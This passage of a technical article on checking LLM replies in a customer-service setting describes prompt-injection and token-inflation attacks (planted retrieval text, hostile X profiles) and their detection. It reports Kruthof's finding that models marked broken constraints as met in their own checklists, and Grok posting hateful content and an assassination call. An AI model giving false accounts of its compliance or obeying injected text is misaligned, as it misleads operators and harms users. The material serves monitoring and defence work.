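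In the shop, the "order_id" field is dangerous because a customer may ask when a parcel will arrive without giving an order number. If the schema requires a string of five digits, the model has to write five digits and may invent them. OpenAI's guide warns that a model will try to fit the schema even when the input is unrelated to it. The shop should therefore allow null and explain in the system prompt when to use it.

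The schema can also contain facts. If a customer has three orders, the shop could list those three order numbers as the only legal values. The model then couldn't output a made-up number, though it could still output the wrong one of the three. Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026) tried something similar in *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, for code that calls web services such as Slack and Google Calendar. They turned each service's official description into constraints, which eliminated calls to non-existent addresses and calls with illegal arguments. When models had to write the whole call, the share of correct calls roughly tripled on average. Adding relevant documentation to the prompt raised that share to more than four times the original level, so the constraints alone must have left many calls that were legal but wrong.

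For the shop, looking up the order in its database after each reply is probably the better solution. Anthropic has to compile every new schema before its first use, so a separate schema for each customer would cause a delay for each one. Neither method can enforce the ban on refund promises, because the "answer" field has to accept ordinary sentences.

### Refusals and truncated replies

A refusal doesn't fit naturally into the shop's schema. A refusal written in the "answer" field passes the format check, as the refusal of the harmless parcel question did, but one written as plain text makes the parser fail. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore report safety refusals separately, and the text of these refusals does not have to match the schema. The shop's software should check for a reported refusal before parsing the reply. It cannot rely on error codes, because Anthropic returns a refusal with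 status code 200, which normally means success.

The separate signal will not catch every refusal, because the model can still decline inside "answer", especially when the reason is one of the shop's own rules. The shop has to count both kinds of refusal to calculate a refusal rate. Forcing a reply into a fixed structure can also suppress a refusal the model would otherwise have given.

Truncation is the other common reason for a broken reply. Operators set a maximum number of tokens, and a reply that reaches it simply stops:

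```text
{"answer": "Your order left our wareh
```

The mask kept every token in this reply within the grammar, but it doesn't guarantee that a reply reaches its closing brace before the token limit. Both APIs report that the limit was the cause, and Anthropic advises retrying with a higher one. A retry with the same limit would probably fail again, so these failures are also not independent.

A truncated reply may contain little text. JSON allows blank space between its elements, so a model can produce valid blank lines until it reaches the limit. OpenAI's guide warns that this can happen in its older JSON mode when the prompt does not ask for JSON, and users on the company's forum report endless line breaks with Structured Outputs too. The format check flags such a reply only as incomplete, but counting its tokens would show the actual problem.

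### What an unexpected field can reveal

Customers' messages and retrieved documents can contain injected instructions, meaning ones that the model follows although they did not come from the operator. Suppose the shop relies on its prompt alone to get JSON, and one day a reply contains a fourth field, "discount_code", which the shop never defined. A strict schema check catches the field immediately, without a judge model, and someone should then find out where it came from.

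However, an extra field is weak evidence of an attack, because models also add fields for harmless reasons, as happened in the small trial of Claude versions. If 500 of 100,000 replies contain a harmless extra field and five contain one caused by injected instructions, only about one alarm in 100 comes from an attack. Field names would help to sort them, since "note" is less suspicious than "discount_code".

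The absence of extra fields proves even less, because an injected instruction can change the text of "answer" or set "escalate" to false without changing the structure. With constrained decoding at OpenAI or Anthropic, a fourth field cannot appear at all. This protects software that might have acted on the extra field, but it also removes a sign of injection. The shop would then need other ways to detect injected instructions, such as checks on the reply's content.

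### Does a required format harm reasoning?

The dispute began with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), by Zhi Rui Tam and colleagues, which tested increasingly strict formats. Models reasoned worse when they had to answer in JSON than when they could write freely. They reasoned almost as well if they answered freely first and then converted the answer. A strict format could help on classification tasks, probably because it limited the possible answers.

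Geng and colleagues report that Will Kurt of .txt, the company behind the constrained decoding tool Outlines, blamed the losses on poor prompts and badly designed schemas. They repeated three of the reasoning tasks with his prompts and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. On school mathematics problems, accuracy was 80.1% without constraints and between 81.6% and 83.8% with them, depending on the tool. On the other two tasks, the gains were at most 3.3 points, and in one case there was no gain.

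These results are compatible because the comparisons differ. Tam and colleagues compared JSON with free text, while Geng and colleagues asked for JSON in every case and compared replies with and without the mask. Asking for JSON could therefore do harm even if constrained decoding does not.

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured both effects on mathematics, science questions and logic puzzles. Six open-weight models averaged 61.5% accuracy when they answered freely. When the prompt asked for a format such as JSON or XML, accuracy fell 4.2 points to 57.3%. Adding constrained decoding lowered it another 1.6 points, to 55.7%, but raised the share of replies in the correct format from 55.7% to 92.2%.

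Three newer commercial models scored no worse on average when the prompt only asked for a format. But one of them, GPT-5.4 nano, lost 59 points on mathematics problems when constrained decoding forced it to answer in XML. In some cases it lost points because it wrote that it would now solve the problem where the answer should have been. It had no such trouble with JSON, and Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained it mainly on JSON.

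Nguyen and colleagues go further and prove that, for a fixed prompt and fixed reasoning, constrained decoding cannot make the correct answer less likely, as long as the schema allows that answer. The proof is short. If *Y* is the correct answer and *Z*₁ to *Z*ₙ are the totals of legal probability at each of its *n* tokens, then

*P*′(*Y*) = *P*(*Y*) / (*Z*₁ × … × *Z*ₙ)

No *Z* is greater than 1, so dividing by them can only raise the probability. In the "escalate" example, if "true" is correct, its probability rises from 24% to 40%. But the chance of a reply that a person would understand as "yes, escalate" falls from 59% to 40%. Under the theorem, "yes" is a wrong answer because software cannot read it. That is reasonable for the shop, whose software would have failed on "yes", but the theorem therefore does not rule out the distortion.

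The proof also doesn't cover constraints on the reasoning itself. In the experiments, which covered models with up to 32 billion parameters, constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding when the prompt and format were the same. The gains were largest when the schema contained a fact about the answer, for example that it must have exactly four letters. Reasoning inside JSON often did worse than reasoning freely, as Tam and colleagues also found.

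The evidence therefore mostly supports the developers' view of the mask and their critics' view of the format. The format's effect depends on the model. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) finds that structured reasoning can leave strong models unaffected but severely harm weaker ones, and it cites another study in which strict enforcement lowered scores by up to 8.7 points.

Requiring a schema carries little risk when the shop's assistant copies a delivery date from a record. Deciding whether a customer qualifies for a refund takes more reasoning, so the model could answer freely first, and a second call could then convert the answer to JSON. In Lee and colleagues' tests, this approach significantly improved results in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened them in two, but it roughly doubles the number of tokens.

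A cheaper option is to add a short explanation field before "answer", so that the model writes its reasons first. OpenAI's models fill in fields in schema order. Anthropic's fill in all required fields before the optional ones, so an optional explanation would come after the answer and could not influence it. Anthropic also warns that a field asking for step-by-step reasoning may trigger a refusal, so adding one could raise a shop's refusal rate even though the model and the customers are the same.

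## Checking replies against the system prompt: a 2026 detector and the Grok incidents

A schema can guarantee that a reply has an "answer" field, but not that the text in the field follows the system prompt, so the shop needs a separate check for each of its rules.

### One function per rule

Each check can take the form of Mohandas's function *H*ₖ(*x*, *y*), which equals 1 when a reply breaks rule *k*. Suppose the shop has added two rules to its prompt: the assistant must write in English and must never use the word "guarantee". Leaving aside the JSON format, which the schema enforces, the shop needs five functions:

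| Rule | The function returns 1 if | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| Under 120 words | The answer has 120 words or more | Code |
| English only | A language detector reports another language | Code |
| Never "guarantee" | The word or a related form appears | Code |
| Never promise a refund | A customer could read the answer as a promise of money | Judge model |
| Discuss only orders | The answer deals with another subject | Judge model |

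Code counts words almost perfectly and recognises the language of all but the shortest replies. Forbidden words are slightly harder to detect, because a search for "guarantee" as a whole word misses "guaranteed". In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had two open-weight models play an Italian version of Taboo, in which players describe a word without using certain other words or their relatives. With its reasoning switched on, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b obeyed the rule on 97.4% of 194 cards. All its violations used a relative of a forbidden word, so a search for the exact words would have missed them all.

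Software can also block forbidden words during generation, as constrained decoding blocks format errors. Blocking them raised the compliance of a small Gemma model from 91.2% to as much as 98.5%, but lowered that of gpt-oss-20b with reasoning from 97.4% to 92.3% or less. Nearly all the remaining failures were descriptions that contained the word to be guessed, which the software didn't block.

Many rules that look easy to check still need a judge model. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) wrote 234 hard constraints for research proposals. All were meant to be checkable from the text, but code could test only 104 of them. Code and a judge model agreed in 96.3% of 2,981 comparisons. Both found few violations, so two checkers that flagged constraints at random, each as often as the real ones did, would still have agreed about 95.6% of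 the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.16.

### Ten rules at once

If the assistant obeys each of *k* rules with probability *p*, and failures are independent, it obeys all of them with probability *p*ᵏ. With ten rules and a 95% success rate on each, it obeys all ten in about 60% of its replies (0.95¹⁰). To obey all ten in 95% of its replies, it would have to obey each one about 99.5% of the time.

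Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models short writing tasks with one to twelve rules and checked every rule with code. With eight rules, the models followed an individual rule about 41% of the time, but followed all eight in 5.7% of replies. GPT-5.5 did best, but it followed all the rules in fewer than half of the tasks with seven rules. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half with three rules or fewer.

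Vasileva found that failures were nearly independent, except where rules depended on the same feature of the text, as when a wrong number of sentences breaks every rule that refers to the sentence count. However, raising the average success rate of 41% per rule to the eighth power gives less than 0.1% of replies obeying all eight rules, far below the observed 5.7%. Much of the difference probably comes from averaging over strong and weak models. If one model obeys each rule 80% of the time and another only 2%, the average is 41%, but the first model still obeys all eight rules in 17% of its replies. An operator using the formula should therefore measure its own model's success rates.

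The formula also assumes that extra rules don't make the existing ones harder to follow. In the test they did. Averaged over all models, the success rate on an individual rule was close to

72.0% × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹

so each additional rule cut it by about 8%. Rules about structure, such as an exact number of sentences, suffered twice as much as rules about words. A ban on a single word held up well. With eight or more rules, the models still obeyed it 89% as often as when it was the only one.

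The shop's assistant should do considerably better than these models did on average. Many of the test rules were puzzles, such as writing a sentence that correctly states its own length, and a 48-word reply failed if the target was 50. The shop only sets an upper limit. Its prompt is also short, whereas a prompt with dozens of rules will often produce violations even if the model follows each rule well.

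Telling models to plan first did not help. Having them revise their replies, or taking the best of five attempts, let them handle only one or two more rules before their success rate fell below half.

If 40% of replies break at least one rule, the shop can't block them all. Mohandas therefore gives each rule a weight *w*ₖ for the severity of a violation and adds up the weights of the broken rules:

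*C*(*x*, *y*) = Σₖ *w*ₖ*H*ₖ(*x*, *y*)

The shop might give a refund promise a weight of 50 and an overlong answer a weight of 1, then block replies that score 10 or more and log the rest.

When nearly every reply breaks a rule, the cause may also be a contradiction in the prompt. Vasileva included 444 impossible tasks, some of which required the word "telephone" while banning the letter "e". No model passed any of them. When a required word clashed with a banned letter, the models used the word in 73% of cases and never avoided the letter. Retrying such a request is pointless, so the operator has to rewrite the prompt.

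### Asking the model whether it complied

The shop could add a true-or-false field "rules_followed" to its schema instead of paying for a judge model, but Kruthof's results suggest that the value would almost always be true.

In that study, seven models wrote research proposals and revised them over six turns. In some runs, a scripted user kept demanding more novelty, a stronger design or another component. The prompts asked for a checklist of the constraints at the end. For the five commercial models under this pressure, a judge model checked hard constraints 4,658 times and found 282 departures, where the proposal stretched or violated the constraint.

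The models' final checklists covered up to 229 of those 282 broken constraints. The models marked 223 as met, sometimes with a hedge, and marked none of the 282 broken or 4,052 satisfied constraints as broken. An operator therefore can't use these checklists to tell whether a proposal complies. Most of the other broken constraints came up elsewhere in the final message. In 22 cases the reply was cut off at its output limit, so the omission isn't evidence that the model was hiding something.

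The judge model may have been wrong, and the checklists right, about some of the 282 departures. A second model examined 50 of them, and its verdicts neither confirmed nor refuted the judge's. But the judge seems to have missed more violations than it wrongly reported. Kruthof and three volunteers also checked 486 of the constraints, without knowing which model had written which proposal. They rated 61 as stretched or violated, including 27 outright violations. The judge rated 26 as stretched or violated, with no outright violations.

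The measured violation rate also depended heavily on which model was the judge. With Claude Opus 4.6 as judge, 7.9% of GPT-5.4's runs under pressure were marked as departing from at least one constraint. When GPT-5.4 judged its own proposals from the same runs, the figure was 42.1%. An operator who replaces the judge model could therefore see the reported violation rate rise sharply even though the assistant hasn't changed. Pressure made compliance worse according to both judges' ratings.

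Forgetting cannot explain the departures, because the models restated the objective and constraints with 97.3% accuracy on average when prompted. The shop therefore cannot test its assistant by asking whether refunds are allowed. The assistant may answer correctly and then promise a refund to an insistent customer.

### Reading the model's hidden states

*Combating Instruction Conflict via Energy-Driven Latent Conflict Detection* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents ELCD, a detector that reads the numbers a model computes internally. It uses neither the model's own verdict nor a judge model. For each token, every layer of a model produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. In Mistral-7B, one of the five models tested, each list has 4,096 numbers. ELCD reads the last layer's hidden states once the reply is complete but before the user sees it.

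To train the detector, the researchers needed replies labelled as compliant or not. They used eight kinds of rule that code can check: letter case, digits, JSON, language, lists, quotation marks, sentence count and word count. In a typical conflict, the task was to describe photosynthesis, and the system prompt required English only while the user's message required French only. The dataset also included the same conflict with the languages swapped. Code labelled each reply, and the researchers checked a random sample of the labels by hand.

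A reply counted as a violation only if the user's instruction conflicted with the system prompt and the reply broke the system prompt's rule. If a model wrote too many words without the user asking it to, the reply counted as normal. ELCD therefore targets cases in which the user overrides the operator, which are only some of the violations the shop cares about.

For each reply, the detector takes the hidden state of the final token and the average of the hidden states over the whole reply. The final state helps if the reply goes wrong only near the end, while the average is less sensitive to individual words. For Mistral-7B, the two together make 8,192 numbers. A small neural network reduces them to two outputs, *a* and *b*, and combines these into a score called the energy:

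*E* = −log(*e*ᵃ + *e*ᵇ)

Energy, a term borrowed from physics, here measures how much the reply looks like a violation. If the outputs are 3 and 1, the energy is −3.1. If they are 0.5 and 0.2, it is −1.1. During training, compliant replies mostly scored between −6 and −3, and violations between −2 and 2. A threshold near −2.5 would pass the first reply and flag the second. The operator sets the threshold using a separate set of labelled replies, and can lower it to catch more violations, though this also produces more false alarms.

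Training compares a compliant reply with a violation and penalises the detector unless the violation scores at least one point higher:

loss = max(0, 1 + *E*(compliant) − *E*(violation))

With energies of −3.1 and −1.1, the gap is two points and the loss is zero. If the violation had scored −2.6, the loss would be 0.5, and training would push the two scores further apart without changing the language model itself.

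The researchers then set the threshold so that the detector caught 95% of violations, and measured the share of compliant replies it wrongly flagged. They tested it on new examples of the eight kinds of rule and on three unfamiliar tasks, including translation, from another benchmark. The table compares these false positive rates with those of the best of five existing detectors.

| Model | ELCD, familiar rules | Best rival, familiar rules | ELCD, unfamiliar tasks | Best rival, unfamiliar tasks |
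|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2.7% | 90.5% | 16.6% | 74.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5.3% | 56.1% | 10.3% | 30.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 92.4% | 12.9% | 90.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 15.7% | 87.2% | 18.1% | 73.8% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 35.1% | 90.0% | 45.0% | 71.0% |

Even with the best of these results, the detector would raise many false alarms in a shop. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 replies are violations. At Mistral-7B's rate for familiar rules, the detector would catch 950 of them and raise about 2,600 false alarms, so about one flag in four would be correct. At its rate for unfamiliar tasks, only one flag in 18 would be correct. The detector could still save money as a first filter, because a judge model would have to read about 3,600 replies in the first case and 17,400 in the second, instead of all 100,000.

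The comparison with the rivals is less impressive than it looks, because two of them examine only the user's message for signs of an attack, and a request to answer in French is not an attack. For the eight familiar kinds of rule, the shop would do much better to check replies directly with the code that labelled the training data. A hidden-state detector would be most valuable for rules that code cannot test, such as the ban on refund promises, but Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments may not cover complex rules about meaning.

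The training data may also have made the task too easy. Only the conflict examples contained a user instruction about format or language, so ELCD may have learned partly to detect that instruction rather than whether the model had obeyed it. The higher false positive rates on unfamiliar tasks would fit this explanation, though such tasks would probably be harder anyway. A good test would use many conversations in which the user tries to override a rule and the model refuses. The results also depend on the training settings. When the researchers raised the required gap from 1 to 1.5 points, the false positive rate for Llama-2-7B rose from 15.7% to 25.7%.

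Running the detector takes very little computation. Its network for Mistral-7B has about 2.1 million weights, while the model has about 7 billion. If the operator's software doesn't save the hidden states during generation, the model has to process the whole conversation again, but without generating any new text.

The shop can't use ELCD if it rents a model through an API that returns only text. An operator who runs an open-weight model can, but has to train a detector for that model and may need to recalibrate it after an update. The operator also has to hold back each reply until it is complete, so customers no longer see the text appear word by word.

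### Grok in May and July 2025

All these checks assume that the system prompt contains the rules the operator wants. In 2025 that assumption failed at least three times for Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that answers posts on the social network X when users tag it. In February, an unauthorised change to the system prompt added an instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk and Donald Trump. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) lists this change as a case of political censorship. The failures in May and July were more conspicuous, and xAI blamed altered instructions for both.

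VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes a statement from xAI that an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May had directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic. People who asked about unrelated subjects, such as business software, received remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim with little evidence. xAI did not say how long the change was active or how it noticed the problem, but journalists and other users were sharing screenshots of the replies.

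Whoever made the change had bypassed xAI's review process. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub and to stop employees from changing them without review. It also promised a round-the-clock team to deal with bad answers that automated systems missed.

Less than eight weeks later, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to the xAI statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July had inserted old instructions. The update affected code that runs before the bot, not the underlying language model. According to the full statement, reposted on the website *groks instructies*, xAI switched the bot off at 3:13 p.m. on 8 July, after the old instructions had been active for about 16 hours.

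xAI's staff tested removing parts of the instructions and identified three lines as the cause. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", another to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and be engaging. As a result, Grok echoed hateful threads when it should have refused to join in. The last two lines would look harmless in a review, and a shop might well want its assistant to match a customer's tone. They became dangerous when Grok was answering extremist posts, a risk that someone reading only the prompt could easily overlook.

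xAI said that technical staff monitored Grok's behaviour and that feedback from users was a significant help. By its own account, staff observed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July, hours after the update and despite the promise of round-the-clock monitoring in May. Few such replies may have appeared overnight, but the bot also stayed online until the afternoon. Afterwards xAI deleted the instructions and tested Grok on simulations of the posts that had triggered the replies. It also said it had added "observability systems" and checks before release, without describing them.

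### Checking the instructions themselves

Suppose a shop employee accidentally restores an old line to the system prompt that offers refunds for late parcels. The assistant then writes "We will refund you in full today", as instructed. If the shop's software copies the rules from the current prompt into the judge model's instructions, the judge will approve the reply. ELCD would probably miss the error too, since it looks for replies that depart from the system prompt the model received. The shop should therefore store the approved rules separately and give those to the judge.

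It can also detect the altered prompt directly with a hash, a short fingerprint that software computes from a text. Changing even one character changes the fingerprint, so the software can compare the current prompt's fingerprint with the approved version's and stop if they differ. Employees who can edit the prompt should not be able to replace the approved fingerprint, because someone who bypasses review, as happened at xAI in May, could otherwise change both.

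The July incident also shows that the software has to check the complete text immediately before sending it to the model. Other code had added the instructions, so a fingerprint of the stored prompt file might still have matched. Since the shop's text also contains a different order record each time, the software would first separate the record from the fixed instructions and then check that nothing else remained.

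Publishing a prompt doesn't prove that it is the one in use. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison searched the history of xAI's published prompts for the line about political correctness and found it had never been there. xAI was updating the public collection by hand, and he recommended updating it automatically whenever xAI deploys a new prompt.

An operator may not see all the instructions its model receives. The Future of Life Institute notes that xAI's collection includes text that xAI inserts before API customers' prompts. Of the eight developers the institute compared, only xAI and Anthropic published system prompts for their leading models, and Anthropic's covered its apps but not its API. The shop can fingerprint its own text, but not anything a provider adds later.

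A fixed probe set helps here because it tests the replies regardless of where the instructions came from. A few ordinary questions about software would probably have revealed the May fault. To catch the July fault, the probes would have needed to include hostile threads like those xAI simulated afterwards. They would also have needed to run more often than the shop's nightly set, since a 16-hour fault can begin and end between two nightly tests.

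Replies can also be unacceptable when the system prompt is intact. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator*, users placed abusive text about Musk in their X profiles in August 2026 and asked Grok to repeat them. Grok posted the text publicly, including a call for his assassination. A fingerprint of the system prompt would not have caught this, because the abusive text came from the profiles, but a judge model that checked each reply for threats before publication could have caught it.

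## Abnormal length and corrupted text: token-inflation attacks and Claude's faults of 2025

A judge model has to interpret a reply's meaning to recognise a threat in it, but simple code can find other faults by checking the token count and stop reason and looking for repeated passages and unexpected characters.

### Setting limits on length

The shop can enforce its 120-word ceiling without statistics, but an operator without such a rule has to work out from past replies which lengths are normal. Suppose an assistant's replies to questions about delivery dates have a median of 80 tokens. Their lengths are skewed, because a reply can easily be 200 tokens longer than the median but can't be more than 80 tokens shorter. Taking logarithms makes the distribution more symmetrical, since halving and doubling a length change its logarithm by the same amount.

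Suppose the natural logarithms of the lengths have a standard deviation of 0.5. Limits three standard deviations either side of the median are then

80 / *e*¹·⁵ ≈ 18 tokens and 80 × *e*¹·⁵ ≈ 359 tokens

If the logarithms follow a normal distribution, about 270 of 100,000 ordinary replies fall outside these limits. Measured directly in tokens, the same replies have a mean length of 91 and a standard deviation of 48. A lower limit three standard deviations below that mean would be negative, so no reply could fall below it. The upper limit would be 236 tokens, which about 1,500 of 100,000 ordinary replies exceed.

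Each task needs its own length limits. Suppose half of all replies give delivery dates and the other half explain how to return a product, and the return replies have a median of 600 tokens and the same spread as the delivery replies. Limits calculated from all replies together would be about 7.5 and 6,400 tokens, so a 3,000-token delivery reply would pass.

Real reply lengths rarely follow a normal distribution exactly, even after taking logarithms. The operator can instead set the limits at quantiles of past replies, for example so that the shortest 0.05% and the longest 0.05% fall outside. This keeps false alarms at about 100 per 100,000 replies as long as the traffic stays the same. This method needs a lot of data, because only five of every 10,000 past replies lie beyond each limit.

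Counting the replies that exceed a length limit is often more informative than tracking the average length. If one delivery reply in 1,000 runs on to 4,000 tokens, the average rises from 91 to 95, which a slight change in customers' questions could also cause, but the number of replies above 359 tokens rises from about 135 to 235 in 100,000. If the operator has set the API to stop at 300 tokens, however, no reply can reach 359, so the operator has to count the replies whose stop reason is the token limit.

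Many models also write out their reasoning, usually hidden from the customer, before they reply. Operators should count these reasoning tokens separately, since the same 80-token answer may follow 500 reasoning tokens or 5,000.

### What unusual lengths can mean

A delivery reply of fewer than 18 tokens may be a good short answer, a truncated answer, or a refusal, including one that cites the length of the request. The model may also have left out its reasoning, as GPT-4 did in June 2023 when it answered questions about primes with little more than "[No]". The stop reason identifies truncated replies and some refusals, but somebody has to read the rest.

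Reasoning can also stop too early at a length that looks normal. *GPT-5.5's reasoning gets stuck at 516 tokens* (2026) describes a developer's audit of 390,195 logged responses from OpenAI models, of which 3,363 had exactly 516 reasoning tokens. Another user ran one hard problem ten times. Four runs stopped at exactly 516 tokens and gave wrong answers, while the other six used 6,000 to 8,000 and were right. OpenAI has not confirmed a cause, and the developer did not claim to have proved that the company cuts reasoning short. Length limits, whether at 18 and 359 tokens or any other pair of values, are unsuited to detecting this fault. A histogram would show it as a spike at 516, which should be about as common as 515 or 517.

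A very long reply may contain leaked text, such as the whole system prompt or a retrieved document, or the model may be repeating the same passage until it reaches the token limit. According to *LoopGuard* (2026), such repetition can reinforce itself, which makes a loop hard to stop once it has begun. Wang, Zou and Min (2025), in *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production*, traced endless repetition in a system for interpreting program code to greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. A retry therefore needs different decoding settings.

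### Checking for loops and stray characters

*When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) uses several checks for loops, one of which looks for a passage of 8 to 120 characters that appears at least four times in a row at the end of the output. A check like this needs no list of suspicious phrases and still works if the token limit cuts the last repetition short. It would also catch the endless blank lines that some users of structured outputs reported. But it misses a numbered list that repeats the same line with only the number changed, and any loop of long paragraphs.

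*Pangu Embedded* (2025) reports more endless loops of sentences and paragraphs than of characters. Its detection method searches for repeated n-grams, which are sequences of *n* adjacent symbols, only within a moving window, because comparing all parts of the text with each other would take too long. Operators who run their own models can also prevent many loops. The method in *Don't Repeat Yourself* (Weidmann, Roush and colleagues, 2026) lowers a token's probability only if the token would continue an exact copy of earlier text. Several popular open-source programs for running models include this method.

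Code can find stray characters by looking up the writing system of each letter. The shop's assistant writes only English, so Thai letters in a reply are suspicious. But they may come from the customer's name, so the code should flag only writing systems that appear in neither the customer's message nor the order record.

This check can't find nonsense written in ordinary letters. OpenAI (2024) explained that ChatGPT had produced meaningless sequences of words on 20 February 2024 because a software change led to wrong calculations on some graphics chips. OECD's *Grok Chatbot Malfunctions, Sends Gibberish Responses to Users* (2026) records that xAI's Grok sent users gibberish in August 2026. An operator can look for such text by having a small language model calculate how improbable each response is. The provider usually has to repair the fault, but the operator can switch models in the meantime.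 Amigo AI switched models in January 2026 to end a six-day incident that Pingoru's *LLM Output Degeneration* (2026) lists.

### Long reasoning behind a normal answer

Some people deliberately lengthen a model's output to run up an operator's bill or slow its service down. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) planted text in documents that an application retrieves. The text made models do a great deal of unnecessary reasoning before they answered the user's question. The table shows average token counts for some of the models and question sets, without and with the attack.

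| Model and questions | Visible answer | Reasoning | Increase in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, short encyclopedia passages | 30 → 40 | 160 → 7,440 | 46× |
| o1, facts from web articles | 70 → 70 | 570 → 7,150 | 13× |
| GPT-5, facts from web articles | 40 → 40 | 560 → 3,610 | 6× |
| Claude 3.7, facts from web articles | 240 → 380 | 340 → 1,710 | 5× |
| Mistral, facts from web articles | 130 → 40 | 1,050 → 3,600 | 3× |

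Checking the visible answer would rarely have revealed an attack. On the web-article questions, the attack didn't change the length of o1's answers, and 95% were correct, compared with 91% without it. Kumar and colleagues tried three safety filters, including Meta's Llama Guard, and none flagged any of the attacks. Newer models were no more resistant. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 used 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack, more than twice as many as Claude 3.7.

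Whether a limit on reasoning tokens would work depends on how much the token count normally varies. If the standard deviation of its logarithm is 0.5, the upper limit is about 4.5 times the median. The average attacked reply from o1 is far above that, while Mistral's average is below it. With a standard deviation of 0.8, the limit would be 11 times the median, and only the two o1 rows of the five would clearly exceed it. A stricter limit quickly leads to many false alarms. *BadThink* (2025), which studies a related attack, counts it as successful when reasoning exceeds twice the normal median. Used as an alarm, that rule would flag about 8% of ordinary replies even with a standard deviation of 0.5.

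Which tokens the operator counts also matters. In the web-article test, o1 read more than 7,000 tokens of input for each question. The reasoning grew thirteenfold, but the total of input, reasoning and answer less than doubled, from about 7,900 tokens to 14,800. An alarm on total tokens would probably have missed the increase. The total would also understate the added cost, because providers generally charge more for output tokens, including reasoning, than for input.

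The attacks were easier to see in coding agents, which write and run programs over many steps. Under the strongest attack, OpenAI's Codex used 4.3 times as many reasoning tokens, and its other output rose from about 2,700 to 9,900 tokens because it wrote extra intermediate files. Its finished programs still passed every test, so an operator checking only their quality would have missed the attack.

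An alarm based on the finished reply goes off after the operator has paid for the tokens. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) predicts the length of the reasoning before the model begins. Its test on 100 ordinary questions and 100 versions altered with the OverThink attack suggests that this prediction could reveal the attack in advance.

### Capping the cost

A token cap limits the cost of a response, whatever the reason for its length. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, point out that an attacker can't get past a cap by making a request look innocent, because a cap doesn't depend on judging whether the request is malicious. But a cap also cuts off the long answers that some honest users need. An instruction to be brief doesn't work as a cap, because the model may ignore it.

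*ReasoningBomb* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much token use varies among honest requests. The open-weight model Qwen3-32B used an average of 1,394 tokens for simple factual questions and 12,662 for competition mathematics. Requests designed to waste tokens averaged 19,698. That is 14 times the normal length in an application that answers only simple questions, so it is easy to notice. It is only about 1.6 times the average for mathematics problems, and many honest replies may be just as long. A tight cap on length is therefore practical for the simple application but not for a general chatbot.

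Liu and colleagues also had a judge model read the first 2,000 tokens of each reply. It flagged 1.3% of the attacks and 1.1% of the legitimate mathematics problems, so it could barely tell them apart. In a simulation where one request in ten was malicious, attackers used 64.3% of the computing time with a cap of 32,000 tokens and 27.4% with a cap of 4,000. However, the lower cap would cut off the average mathematics answer less than a third of the way through.

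Gu and colleagues list larger increases from other attacks, including one on agents that multiplied the cost of a request by up to 658 while the agents still completed their tasks. These factors are hard to compare because, when an attack makes a model write until it reaches its cap, the factor mainly reflects how far the cap is above the normal length. Agents also need a token budget for the whole task, because 50 calls of 4,000 tokens each stay within a cap of 4,000 tokens per call but use 200,000 tokens in total.

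Length limits based on past replies assume that those replies were normal. A dishonest provider that charges by the token could lengthen replies from the first day, leaving the operator with no normal replies to compare them with. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, tried five ways of doing this, and each made replies more than ten times as long on average. They also tested for inflation by sending a request that makes a normal model write much more but has little further effect on a model whose replies are already inflated. The test detected 85.1% of cases on average, with a false positive rate below 2%.

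### Three faults in Claude, August and September 2025

Claude's replies got worse for some users over several weeks in the summer of 2025, although nobody had attacked it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes this to three faults in the systems that run the models.

| Fault | Effect | Models and dates | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | Ordinary requests went to servers set up for inputs of up to a million tokens | Sonnet 4, from 5 August, fix deployed 4 September | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
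| Corrupted output | Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, obvious syntax errors in code | Opus 4 and 4.1, 25–28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August – 2 September | Not given |
| Lost tokens | The most probable next token sometimes dropped out of consideration | Haiku 3.5, 26 August – 4 September; probably Opus 3, until 12 September; possibly Sonnet 4 | Not given |

The routing fault grew worse on 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests sent more of them to the wrong servers, and the worst hour came on 31 August. Customers who used Claude through other companies' platforms were much less affected. At most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers on Amazon's platform, and fewer than 0.0004% on Google's, although the fix reached those platforms only in mid-September.

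In December 2024 Anthropic noticed that its software sometimes dropped the most probable token, because steps of the calculation used different numerical precision and could identify different tokens as the most probable. Engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they corrected the precision and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a separate bug in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. That bug appeared only with certain model configurations and numbers of requests processed together, so the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time. Anthropic has since replaced the approximate method with an exact one.

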